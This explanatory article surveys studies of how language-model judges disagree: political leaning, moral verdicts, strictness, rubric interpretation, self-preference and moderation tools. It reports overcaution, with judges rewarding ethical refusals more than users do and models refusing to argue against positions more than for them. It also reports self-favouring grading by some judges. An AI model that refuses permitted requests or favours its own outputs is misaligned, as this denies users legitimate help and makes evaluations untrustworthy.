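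This comparison could not show that the base model was responsible, because the developers of the ten models had also used different data and methods. Christian and colleagues then looked at the probabilities that Llama and Gemma themselves assign to the same words, and found the same difference even in versions that had only been pretrained. They also trained their own reward models from both bases with identical preference data and settings, saving a copy every 1,000 steps. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed until about a third of the way through training. More data reduced the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to make the difference between Llama and Gemma small, and reward models based on Qwen still differed from both after that many.

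The controlled training makes this convincing evidence that a judge's values depend partly on its base model. It doesn't show a party-political leaning, since people on the left and right value both freedom and love, and judging one-word answers is very different from grading an essay. But it does count against the simplest version of the technical view, because the ten reward models perform similarly on a standard accuracy benchmark, and an operator who looked only at accuracy would miss the difference in their values.

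Aldahoul and colleagues attribute political leaning mainly to post-training, while Christian and colleagues trace agency and communion to pretraining. Both findings could be right. Companies may post-train their models towards similar ideals, such as fairness and kindness, which would help explain why the models share a political leaning. Their base models could still give them different priorities on other questions.

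### Moral verdicts without parties

Judges also disagree about moral questions unrelated to party politics. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers can blame the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or ask for more information. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had three models judge the 1,000 posts that had divided readers most, out of more than 3,000.

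Before the models saw each other's verdicts, GPT-4.1 blamed only the other person in 79% of posts in one run and 85% in another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in about 55% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 51%. Gemini blamed only the narrator in about a third of posts, far more often than the other two. GPT-4.1 and Gemini reached the same verdict on just 54% of posts.

In its explanations, GPT-4.1 appealed more often to personal autonomy and honest communication, whereas Claude and Gemini put more weight on empathetic dialogue. If someone refuses to lend a brother money, for example, a judge that stresses autonomy may find nothing wrong, while one that stresses empathy may object to how the person refused. This looks like a difference in moral leaning, but GPT-4.1 may simply have sided with whoever was telling the story. To find out, researchers would have to give the model each person's account.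 This is a serious possibility, because a later paper by the same researchers cites work in which models endorsed both sides' accounts of the same conflict in nearly half of cases.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen then let pairs of models debate their disagreements. When GPT-4.1 and Gemini replied simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six debates, while Gemini changed its verdict in 41% of them. A panel that deliberates this way would mostly adopt GPT-4.1's verdicts, whereas a panel that averages scores would give both models equal weight. When the models replied in turn, however, GPT-4.1 readily conformed to verdicts it had already seen, so the order of replies affected the outcome.

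Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested how stable such verdicts are. They used 2,939 posts and four models: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. They first changed the posts while keeping the conflict the same, then changed the instructions for a smaller sample.

| What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
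| Nothing (same prompt again) | 4–13%, depending on the model |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| An added appeal, such as "everyone says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| The point of view or style of narration | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions at all | 55.0% |

In one post, a man's girlfriend asked for caffeinated tea, and he questioned the request because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models blamed nobody, but three blamed him when the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here".

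Pairs of models disagreed on 29% of the original posts on average, so moving the instructions changed the verdict almost as often as replacing the judge. That comparison slightly overstates the effect of moving the instructions, because the sample for the instruction tests contained more close calls than the full set. The 55% is also partly an artefact, because models without instructions often gave advice and blamed nobody, and another model had to translate the advice into a verdict. Two people who did the same translation agreed on only 66% of the responses.

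Some of the changes were systematic, so they would not cancel out over thousands of posts as random changes mostly would. The models blamed only the narrator in 38% of cases with the usual instructions and in 9% without any instructions. An operator who measures a judge's strictness with one prompt therefore cannot assume it will be the same with another. Models that reason at length before answering were not much steadier, and about 19% of their verdicts changed between prompts.

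### How judges rate refusals

A judge's moral values can also affect which answers it rewards. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, used nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question and pick the better of two models' answers. Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs. Some answers were ethical refusals, in which a model declined because the request might be harmful. Others were technical refusals, in which a model cited a limitation such as having no access to current news.

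| | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusals: comparisons won | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusals: won, leaving out ties | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusals: comparisons won | 16% | 27% | 24% |
| Technical refusals: won, leaving out ties | 26% | 31% | 27% |

The judges called far fewer ties than users did, which raises their percentages for both kinds of refusal. Without the ties, judges and users nearly agree about technical refusals, but the judges still prefer ethical refusals more than twice as often as users do. Pasch calls this "moderation bias" and suggests that the judges reward the caution their developers trained into them. That explanation would fit the pattern, but the study does not test it.

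Pasch sensibly takes no position on whether the judges or the users are right. Someone who has just asked for something harmful is not an impartial judge of a refusal. The instruction to pick the better answer also doesn't specify whether "better" means better for the user or better for everyone, so judges and users may have read it differently. Either way, a company that trains a chatbot on these judges' verdicts will probably get one that refuses more often than its users would like.

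### Does a stance predict a verdict?

Critics of stance tests object that the results change with the wording of the question. Aldahoul and colleagues tried five other wordings of their voter prompt. For most of these, the 33 models that usually took a position gave answers that agreed with their original ones at an average kappa of about 0.7. The researchers call the positions "essentially invariant", which is too strong. If a model supports half of the proposals and opposes the other half, a kappa of 0.7 means that about 14 of its 92 answers changed. That is enough to reorder models with similar scores, but probably not to turn a liberal model into a conservative one. The objection is even weaker against *IssueBench*, which averages across a thousand wordings of each request.

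A more serious objection is that a model's opinions may not affect its verdicts. Let s be a model's stance on an issue, from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour), and let w be the number of points that a full-strength stance adds to or takes from its score for a text. If two equally good essays argue for and against the proposal, the judge's scores will differ by:

gap = 2 × w × s

A judge with a strong stance (s = 0.8) and a w of 0.1 would score the essays 0.16 points apart, while a judge with a mild stance (s = 0.3) and a w of 1 would score them 0.6 points apart. The more moderate model would be the more slanted judge, but stance tests would not show this because they measure only s.

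In some tasks, a judge's political leaning seems to have little effect on its verdicts. Llama 3.1 70B took sides in its own essays for *IssueBench*, yet when it labelled other essays it agreed closely with human annotators and almost never mistook an argument in favour for one against. The judges in *PoliticsBench* also gave nearly the same grades, despite their different politics. In other tasks, the leaning shows up in the verdicts. Fulay and colleagues found this leaning in the scores themselves, and the models that Loru and colleagues tested wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning news sites more often than other reliable sites.

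The rubric may explain the difference. Llama had detailed instructions for recognising each stance, whereas the reward models had no rubric and the news-site raters had no definition of reliability. If so, a model's own leanings affect its verdicts mainly where the rubric is missing or vague, as defenders of the technical view would expect. This is a conjecture from a handful of studies with different models and tasks. Recognising which side an essay takes is also easier than deciding how good it is, and a precise rubric is much harder to write for quality than for stance.

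An operator can measure the gap directly by giving the judge matched texts from opposing sides, with the same rubric and prompt it will use in practice. Somebody has to decide that the texts match, which is easy when only a name changes, as in *Poli-Bias*, but much harder with essays for and against abortion. Those essays rest on different moral premises, and readers who disagree about abortion may also disagree about whether the essays are equally good.

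## What happens when several judges grade the same political text

To tell whether strictness or leaning explains a gap between judges, researchers need scores from several judges on texts that favour different sides, and a formula like this:

score = a + b × side + g(judge) + d(judge) × side

Suppose the score runs from 0 (no bias) to 10 (extreme bias), and "side" is −1 for a text that favours the left and +1 for one that favours the right. Then a is the average score, and b shows whether the judges as a group find more bias in texts that favour the right. The other two terms vary by judge. Strictness, g, raises or lowers all of a judge's scores equally, while leaning, d, raises its scores for one side and lowers them for the other.

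Here is an invented example with a = 4 and b = 0:

| | g | d | Score for left-leaning text | Score for right-leaning text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judge | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Strict judge | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Judge with a leaning | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The judge with a leaning has the same average score as the typical judge, so an operator who compared only averages would consider them interchangeable. Subtracting one of a judge's scores from another removes its strictness, g, which is in both scores, but doesn't remove its leaning, d, when the two texts favour different sides. When a single judge ranks chatbots, its strictness therefore has little effect on the ranking, but its leaning can change it.

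Researchers who study exams use similar formulas and call strictness "severity". *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies one to human and LLM raters of summaries:

log (probability of the next higher mark / probability of this mark) = quality of the text − severity of the rater − severity of the criterion − difficulty of that step

One extra unit of severity divides the odds of the higher mark by about 2.7. This formula has no term for leaning, so researchers have to check separately whether a rater is harsher on some texts than its general severity predicts. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring in two languages, looked for both severity and leaning. It made five comparisons between versions of judge models, and severity changed in all five, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. An operator who accepts an update can therefore get a stricter judge.

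Judges also differ in strictness on non-political tasks. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models check 600 answers to difficult exam questions against the correct answers. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, but the share of their mistakes that came from accepting a wrong answer differed by up to 56 percentage points between models. A judge with average accuracy makes only about 21 mistakes on 600 answers, so that gap amounts to roughly 12 answers. The accuracy figure is also a little circular, because the researchers took the correct verdict on 553 of the answers from the judges' own near-unanimous votes.

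### What the formula can miss

The formula can detect only a judge that leans differently from the others. If every judge is two points harsher on right-leaning essays, the whole difference goes into b, and the essays themselves seem more biased. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) illustrates how this could happen. It compared how human experts and language models labelled the ideology of news articles, and found that all of them reacted to the same cues. Sentiment towards Democratic figures moved their labels to the left, and sentiment towards Republican figures moved them to the right. This may often be a sensible inference, but annotators who all make it will agree even when it is wrong. Researchers can avoid the problem by using texts that are identical except for a name, because b must then be zero.

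There is no separate term for how a judge interprets the rubric. If one judge counts a list of achievements as praise and another does not, the difference goes into g when both sides' texts contain such lists, and into d when mostly one side's texts do. A large d therefore doesn't prove a political preference, but it is a reason to read the disputed texts.

The meaning of g also depends on the scale. On a scale from "no bias" to "extreme bias", a constant shift reflects how strict the judge is. On a scale from left to right, a constant shift is a political leaning, because a judge that moves every text one point to the left treats mirror-image texts differently. A strict judge on this scale scores texts on both sides further from the middle.

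### Four judges and two encyclopedias

The audit of Grokipedia and Wikipedia comes close to the test in the formula. Vlahos and colleagues at Ghent University studied articles about 1,394 politicians from 145 countries who had served in government between 2016 and 2023. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4, Mistral Medium 3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each rated every article once, from −2 (against the politician) to +2 (in favour).

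The researchers measured ideology using political experts' ratings of each politician's party on nine dimensions: economic left and right, immigration, LGBT equality, women's equality at work, cultural inclusivity, secularism, political pluralism, populism, and clientelism (handing out benefits in return for votes). This was a good choice because a language model's ratings of the parties could have contained the same leanings the audit was meant to detect.

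In the table, "average bias" is the average distance of the ratings from zero, regardless of direction.

| Judge | Neutral, Grokipedia | Neutral, Wikipedia | Average bias, Grokipedia | Average bias, Wikipedia | Gap | Gap relative to Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15.2% | 34.7% | 0.946 | 0.707 | 0.239 | 34% |
| Grok | 65.6% | 70.0% | 0.424 | 0.383 | 0.041 | 11% |
| Mistral | 79.2% | 86.7% | 0.284 | 0.192 | 0.093 | 48% |
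| DeepSeek | 84.2% | 89.7% | 0.203 | 0.127 | 0.076 | 60% |

All four judges, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia, which Grok writes. An operator would therefore get the same answer from any of them about which encyclopedia is more neutral. The choice of judge would matter if the operator wanted to put a warning on every biased article, because Claude would flag 85% of Grokipedia's articles and DeepSeek would flag 16%.

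Grok found 11% more bias in Grokipedia, which it wrote, than in Wikipedia, a result Vlahos and colleagues consider particularly striking. It rules out blatant self-preference, but the other judges found 34% to 60% more bias in Grokipedia, so Grok's gap is the smallest even though Grok is the second-strictest judge. Grok may have rated its own articles too leniently, or, as the researchers suggest, it may distinguish poorly between articles in general. Having the same judges rate two encyclopedias that Grok did not write would help separate these explanations.

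Claude's ratings also lean positive, which strictness alone would not explain. A judge with a narrower idea of neutrality should find more bias in both directions, but Claude rated 55.1% of articles as biased in favour of the politician and only 19.8% as biased against, while the other judges' verdicts were more evenly split. With ideology held constant, Claude's ratings were more positive than Mistral's by 0.35 points for Wikipedia and 0.47 for Grokipedia, while DeepSeek's and Grok's were within 0.05 points of Mistral's. Claude apparently detects praise more readily than criticism, or counts more things as praise, which would matter to a government press office as much as to an opposition party.

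The four judges gave identical ratings to 33.7% of Wikipedia's articles but only 14.2% of Grokipedia's. Their overall agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.40. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges rated how positive or negative sentences were, their alpha with the average human rating was 0.96. The two figures are not strictly comparable, partly because those sentences ranged from very negative to very positive, which makes agreement easier. Still, the same models had a lower alpha when they rated toxicity, 0.91 to 0.94, and the human raters also agreed less about toxicity.

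### The missing test for leaning

Vlahos and colleagues then estimated how the ratings varied with ideology. Each number in the table is the change in an article's rating when the politician's party is one standard deviation higher on a given ideological dimension. A standard deviation measures how much the parties typically differ.

| Party's position | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| More economically right-wing | +0.221 | −0.005 |
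| More committed to political pluralism | +0.119 | +0.038 |
| More supportive of LGBT equality | −0.095 | +0.077 |
| Less populist | −0.066 | −0.025 |
| More supportive of women's equality at work | −0.050 | +0.005 |
| More culturally inclusive | −0.047 | −0.024 |
| More open to immigration | +0.026 | +0.036 |

For Wikipedia, only the figures for LGBT equality and immigration are statistically significant. For Grokipedia, all the figures are significant except the one for immigration. Secularism and clientelism had no significant effect on either encyclopedia's ratings. On average, the judges found that Grokipedia flatters right-wing politicians and that Wikipedia slightly flatters socially liberal ones. Together, the judges' identity and the nine dimensions explain 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's.

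Testing whether a particular judge has a leaning would require the term d, which lets the effect of ideology differ between judges, but neither the main text nor the appendix includes it. The equations have nine terms for ideology and three for the other judges' overall shifts from Mistral, so they treat ideology as having the same effect on all four judges.

Every judge rated the same articles, so the figure of 0.221 is the average of the four judges' separate figures. Each judge's figure could be about 0.22, but Claude's could also be 0.50 and the others' about 0.13, or Grok's could be close to zero. The finding that all four judges consider Grokipedia more biased does not show which of these is true, because it concerns the amount of bias and not whom the bias favours.

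Claude and Grok agreed more than any other pair of judges (weighted kappa 0.62), although Claude usually comes out left of centre in stance tests and some tests place Grok on the right. This suggests that politics does not explain most of the disagreement between judges, but the evidence is weak because Claude and Grok were also the two strictest judges, which raises their agreement for a reason unrelated to politics.

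The missing terms would be easy to add, since the 11,152 ratings already exist, but they would need careful interpretation. A strict judge that doubles every rating would also double the effect of right-wing ideology in Grokipedia, from 0.22 to 0.44, and could be mistaken for a judge with a political leaning. The Wikipedia ratings can distinguish the two, because the average effect there is about zero and would stay about zero when doubled. A judge that more readily detects praise of right-wing politicians should show a larger effect in both encyclopedias, for example 0.32 in Grokipedia and 0.10 in Wikipedia.

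Even then, a leaning shared by all four judges would remain hidden. The researchers also did not compare the ratings with human ones, so Grokipedia's apparent favouritism towards the right could partly reflect the models' own baseline for what is normal. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same judges' ratings showed no such favouritism in Wikipedia.

### Three judges and the meaning of "help"

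In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas and colleagues tested three judges and found that how much the judges disagreed depended heavily on the question. The questions covered even-handedness, refusals and hedging (adding caveats or opposing arguments).

| | Even-handedness (kappa) | Refusals (correlation) | Hedging (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gemini and Command A | 0.20 | −0.35 | 0.65 |
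| GPT-5.4-mini and Command A | 0.61 | −0.49 | 0.61 |

The judges broadly agreed about hedging, so they were not incompatible overall. Command A disagreed with the other judges on refusals, where it applied the scale backwards. Gemini differed from the rest on even-handedness, where it used a narrower definition of "help".

A majority vote would have corrected the first problem, since Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini would have outvoted Command A. But in the dispute over "help", it would mostly have adopted the laxer reading. The researchers checked 12 of these cases by hand, covering about a tenth of the 111 combinations of language and topic in which the dispute arose, and rejected the laxer reading in nearly all of them. Voting works well when one judge blunders, but badly when two judges share a reading that the rubric's writers did not intend.

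The judges' grades for their own passages also show how hard self-preference is to measure. Command A preferred its own passages by 12.9 points, with a confidence interval well above zero (9.9 to 16.4). The same comparison using the other two judges' grades gave differences of 0.2 points for GPT-5.4-mini and −0.45 points for Gemini.

Gemini's result is weak evidence that it doesn't favour itself. The difference of 0.45 points is one pair out of 222, and the other two judges had passed almost all of Gemini's pairs, which left little room for Gemini to favour itself by this measure. Gemini was also much stricter than GPT-5.4-mini overall, but not on its own passages. In the main study, it gave itself the highest score of the 11 models, 99.6%. This may be deserved, because Gemini also gave 98.8% to Mistral Large and 97.1% to Mistral Small, but Gemini may also write in the way it rewards as a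 judge.

Amayuelas and colleagues report that the same topics scored worst and the same side was at a disadvantage whichever of the three judges did the grading. In the main study, which Gemini graded alone, 85.5% of pairs were even-handed overall, but on gender, immigration and climate change only 60% to 75% were. When a model helped one side more, that side was the position's supporters 11.5 times as often as its opponents.

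On the three worst topics, the models were asked to write passages for or against gender policies, migration and environmental policies. Supporting these is usually the left's position in Western countries, so the pattern suggests that the models that wrote the passages lean left. The judges' agreement does not rule out that they share this lean. The count of refusals is better evidence because it did not rely on an LLM judge. The researchers searched for typical refusal phrases and checked every hit by hand. The models refused to write the case against a position 2.86 times as often as the case for it, although three models accounted for most of these refusals.

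### A balanced text that scores as left-leaning

Judges can also agree closely because a rubric shifts all their scores in the same direction. In *PoliticsBench*, judges with different political leanings agreed closely. They also scored three control texts on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The left-leaning text scored 50.1 on average, the right-leaning text −62.3, and the balanced text 15.5.

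The rubric is a simpler explanation than the obvious one, that the judges share a left lean. The judges only rate ten traits from 0 to 20. The benchmark then calculates the text's position on the left–right scale by subtracting 10 from each rating, multiplying the results by fixed weights and adding them up. Five traits count towards the left and five towards the right. "Nuanced pragmatism", which includes balancing competing values, counts towards the left with a weight of 0.875, while "moral certainty" counts towards the right with a weight of 1.

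A balanced text almost has to be high on pragmatism and low on certainty. Suppose it gets 18 for pragmatism, 4 for certainty and a neutral 10 for everything else:

0.875 × (18 − 10) − 1 × (4 − 10) = 7 + 6 = 13

That is close to 15.5 without any leaning in the judges. The three judges' scores for the balanced text had a standard deviation of only 1.59, which also fits this explanation. Judges that disagree about politics could still agree that a text is nuanced.

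The misplaced centre changes how far each model appears to be from neutral. *PoliticsBench* gives Grok an average of −7.8 and Llama 38.6, so Grok seems much closer to neutral. Measured from the balanced text's score of 15.5, the two are about equally far away, with Grok 23.3 points to the right and Llama 23.1 points to the left. One control text is not enough to recalibrate a benchmark, since a different balanced text might score 5 or 25. Replacing the judges would probably not help, because the bias seems to come from the weights.

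### Which side an answer takes

Judges agree less when they place an answer on one side of a dispute than when they rate traits, as they did in *PoliticsBench*, even though placing an answer seems simpler. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied whether a chatbot's position changes when a question uses one side's vocabulary, such as "illegal immigrants" instead of "undocumented migrants". They asked ten models about ten contentious topics and had Gemma 3 27B, Command A and Llama 4 Scout place each written answer on a five-point scale.

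Pairs of judges put an answer in the same category (for, against or neutral) only 61% to 72% of the time. Agreement was 70% to 78% on answers from the seven open models, and 40% to 58% on those from Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Judges who picked each category with equal odds would agree 33% of the time. The three commercial models may have given more guarded answers, which are harder to assign to a side.

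Despite this, the main conclusion was the same whichever judge did the scoring. All ten models' answers moved towards the side whose vocabulary or assumptions the question contained. Replacing the panel's median score with a single judge's score changed the estimated size of the shift by 0.09 points on average.

However, the researchers also counted how often a change of vocabulary made a model switch sides, and here the choice of judge mattered a lot. The share of question pairs with a switch was:

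| Scored by | Seven open models | Three commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the three judges | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| Command A | 7.8% | 0.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 20.5% | 11.3% |

The formula helps to explain how both results can be true. Suppose one judge scores a pair of answers 5 and 3, and another scores them 4 and 2. The shift is two points for both judges, but only the second judge's scores count as a switch, because they fall on opposite sides of 3, the neutral score. A constant difference between judges disappears when researchers subtract one score from the other, but it can double the number of switches they count.

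Each judge's average scores would easily show whether Llama 4 Scout places answers further towards one side, which would be a leaning, or just uses the neutral category less, which would be a kind of strictness. The difference hardly matters for a newspaper reporting that a chatbot "changes sides" in one case out of five, or in one out of thirteen, because the headline depends on the judge either way.

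Members of the research team also scored 200 answers. Their scores correlated at 0.85 with the panel's median, and they chose the same side 80.5% of the time. But all 200 answers came from open models, so this check does not cover the answers on which the judges disagreed most.

### Adding the author's name

Changing only a text's supposed author gives a much cleaner test, because any change in a judge's score must come from the attribution or from chance. For *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, published in *Science Advances*, Germani and Spitale had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 topics, from lockdowns to the war in Gaza. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement ten times, from 0% to 100%, once without an author and nine times with a different one, such as "a person from France" or another language model. This produced 192,000 ratings.

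Without an author, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of judge and writer. Naming "a person from China" lowered it for all four judges. The effect was largest on politics and international relations:

| Judge | Change in agreement, compared with no author |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 points |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 points |
| Mistral | −4.5 points (not statistically significant) |
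| OpenAI o3-mini | −2.6 points |

In one case, DeepSeek's agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the stated author changed from "a person" to "a person from China". DeepSeek explained that the statement conflicted with the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal, publicly funded healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author became "a person from the USA", because the proposal did not fit the American system.

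These explanations suggest that the judges rated whether the statement fitted what someone from that country would be expected to believe, instead of whether it was right. Germani and Spitale also interpret the effect as this kind of shortcut, not as hostility towards Chinese people, though they mention training that rewards politically cautious answers as another possible cause. Even if the shortcut explanation is correct, the effect harms a recognisable group. A Chinese dissident's post would score worse than the same post by anyone else, and much worse with DeepSeek than with o3-mini.

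The direction of the effect also depended on the topic. On Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements by Chinese authors and slightly less with those by Americans. A single correction for "bias against Chinese authors" would therefore make some of its scores worse.

Germani and Spitale conclude that these models do not have sharply different ideologies, because agreement was high when no author was named. The result counts against the idea that every model promotes its home country's politics. But the same four models had written the statements, and probably wrote moderate ones that most models would accept. On Taiwan, where the statements took clearer positions, DeepSeek's agreement when no author was named was 92% with its own statements and 56% with Grok's. This looks like a real difference in political stance, which removing the names would not eliminate.

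In *Poli-Bias*, by contrast, hiding the countries' names barely changed Claude's scores. Abboud and colleagues gave their judges five defined kinds of disparity, described each point on the scale, and required quotations from both responses. Germani and Spitale asked for overall agreement, which lets a judge decide what agreeing with a statement by a Chinese author means. The studies also used different models, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference, but the comparison supports the idea that vague questions leave more room for a judge's leaning to affect its scores.

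People react to political names as well. In a 2018 experiment by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, human coders were more likely to rate a statement positively when it carried the name of the Austrian Greens, and negatively when it carried the name of the far-right Freedom Party. The names of the centrist parties had no effect. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) gave the same 200 statements to four language models and had each model label every statement both without a party name and with each of four party names attached. An operator can copy this design with its own posts and rubric in an afternoon.

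### Strictness, rubric reading and leaning in the results

| Result | Most likely explanation | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek calls 86.9% of encyclopedia articles neutral, Claude 25% | Strictness, and Claude's greater sensitivity to praise | The effect of ideology for each judge in each encyclopedia |
| Gemini finds 85.9% of pairs even-handed, GPT-5.4-mini 97.2% | Rubric reading | Independent human grades for a larger sample of disputes |
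| A balanced text scores 15.5 towards the left | The rubric's weights, which affect all judges alike | Rescoring without pragmatism and certainty |
| Llama 4 Scout finds twice as many switches of side | Strictness or leaning | Each judge's average score and use of "neutral" |
| Agreement falls when the author is Chinese | A reading of the task that works like a leaning | An instruction to ignore whether the view fits the author |
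| DeepSeek agrees less with Grok's statements on Taiwan | Leaning | Statements for and against independence, matched in quality |

On present evidence, the largest gaps between judges come from differences in how strictly they grade and how they read the rubric. This supports the technical view's claim that disagreement between judges need not be political. Choosing a judge can still involve values, because someone has to decide how much praise an encyclopedia may contain and whether a rebuttal counts as help.

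There is much less evidence on leaning, partly because few researchers have looked for it in the right way. The encyclopedia audit left out the term that would detect it, and the comparisons in *Clash of Languages* and *Framing the Narrative* cannot detect a leaning that all the judges share. The clearest differences between judges are on China, about which the models' home countries hold opposing official positions. To test for left or right leaning within one country, researchers still need to run a simple experiment in which several judges use the same rubric to grade pairs of texts that people from both sides accept as equally good.

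## Content moderation and whether a written policy settles the verdict

Platforms are using language models for more of their moderation. Meta wrote in a 2025 integrity report that LLMs were beginning to outperform people "for select policy areas", according to WYSU (2025). It also used them to screen out from review posts that almost certainly broke no rule. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta then began testing LLM-based tools for enforcing its rules and planned to rely less on moderation contractors. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* cites a Financial Times report that LLMs have already replaced half of Meta's requests for human review. For some types of content, they are due to handle 90% of moderation tasks by the end of 2026.

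San Jose Inside's *Meta Reveals Plan to Replace Human Moderators With AI* quotes Meta's argument that AI "doesn't replace human judgment" but helps the company apply it more consistently. This argument applies the technical view to moderation and implies that two competent models given the same policy should remove nearly the same posts.

### Seven systems without a policy

Fasching and Lelkes built each hostile sentence from "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hateful phrase and, usually, a call to exclude or harm the group. Every group appears in the same 7,668 sentences, with only its name changed. Average scores ranged from 0.514 for Google's Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation tool, with GPT-4o at 0.569 and Mistral Large at 0.797.

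The gaps between systems also depended on which group the sentences targeted. The table shows average scores for the same hostile sentences about two groups, for the six systems with scores for both.

| System | "Woke people" | Christians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation tool | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
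| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 |

Strictness alone cannot explain the last row, because OpenAI's tool gave the lowest score for one group and the second-highest for the other. OpenAI's definition of hate probably explains much of it, since it covers religion, race, gender and several other characteristics but does not mention political beliefs. Mistral's tool scored attacks on both groups about equally. A platform that chooses between these tools is therefore deciding whether to protect political groups as it protects religious ones. The scores do not show that OpenAI's tool leans against "woke people", since its definition would leave their opponents unprotected too.

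The systems also disagreed about slurs in friendly sentences such as "All X are great people". When X was a racial slur, Claude gave scores between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave scores between 0.018 and 0.142. Mistral's tool gave more than 0.99 to friendly sentences about Ku Klux Klan members, while OpenAI's gave 0.03. Only some definitions of hate speech include support for hateful organisations, so either score could be right, depending on the platform's rules.

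These numbers are not on a common scale, because the moderation tools return their confidence that a sentence breaks a rule, while the general-purpose models rated how hateful it was. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs, and template sentences lack the context and coded language of real posts. It is also hard to say whose posts the results affect, because the big platforms do not disclose which systems they use. In Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Fasching calls it "highly likely" that these platforms use or are considering such systems.

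Fasching and Lelkes gave the models no definition of hate speech because they wanted to study each model's implicit definition. This is the study's most important limit, since a defender of the technical view can reply that the models disagreed because they had no rules to apply.

### Giving the model a definition

Older moderation classifiers learn a company's rules from labelled examples, so the company has to label new examples and retrain the classifier whenever it changes a rule. A policy-conditioned model instead receives the written policy with each post and returns a verdict under it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released with open weights in October 2025, works this way and reasons about how the policy applies before it answers. Other models skip this reasoning to answer faster. Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian article on decision models and content moderation, describes PolicyLM-1.7B,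 a model from the company Musubi that is meant to apply a plain-English policy in under 50 milliseconds. Users can rewrite the policy without retraining the model.

If such models follow policies faithfully, choosing one is mostly a technical decision. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested how much a definition helps. Their evaluation, HateDecide, uses four sets of English texts, each with its own definition of hate speech. The definitions differ on contested points. One excludes attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual, while another covers hostility towards people for any innate characteristic.

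The researchers ran seven models with and without the relevant definition. Six were decision models, which pick from a list of allowed answers instead of writing text, and the seventh was CoPE, a moderation model. For the decision models, adding the definition changed between 2.8% and 28% of verdicts. But across the 28 combinations of model and dataset, it improved agreement with the human labels in 8, reduced it in 8 and had no clear effect in 12. One small model changed 21% of its verdicts on one dataset, bringing 7% into agreement with the labels and 14% out of agreement. CoPE agreed less with the labels on three of the four datasets when given the definition, although its developers had trained it to apply supplied policies.

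A drop in agreement does not prove that a model ignored the definition, because the annotators may not have followed it themselves. For one dataset, the researchers also had to take the definition from an earlier study. They did not run this comparison on the two most capable models they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol.

Luna and Sol did receive the same definition, question and answer options, but their results still differed greatly. In the dataset with the borrowed definition, 594 of 1,924 posts are labeled "hate". Luna flagged 94% of these, but only 49% of all the posts it flagged had that label. Sol flagged 78% of them, and 64% of all its flagged posts had the label. These rates imply that Luna flagged about 1,140 posts (59% of the total) and Sol about 720 (38%). Imperfect labels may make either model look worse than it is, but they cannot explain why two models from one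 company differ by more than 400 posts under the same definition.

This looks mainly like a difference in strictness, which a platform could reduce by moving the threshold if the model returns a usable score. *FlexGuard* (2026) presents a moderation model designed for this kind of adjustment. In its tests, existing moderators that did well at one level of strictness could do much worse at another.

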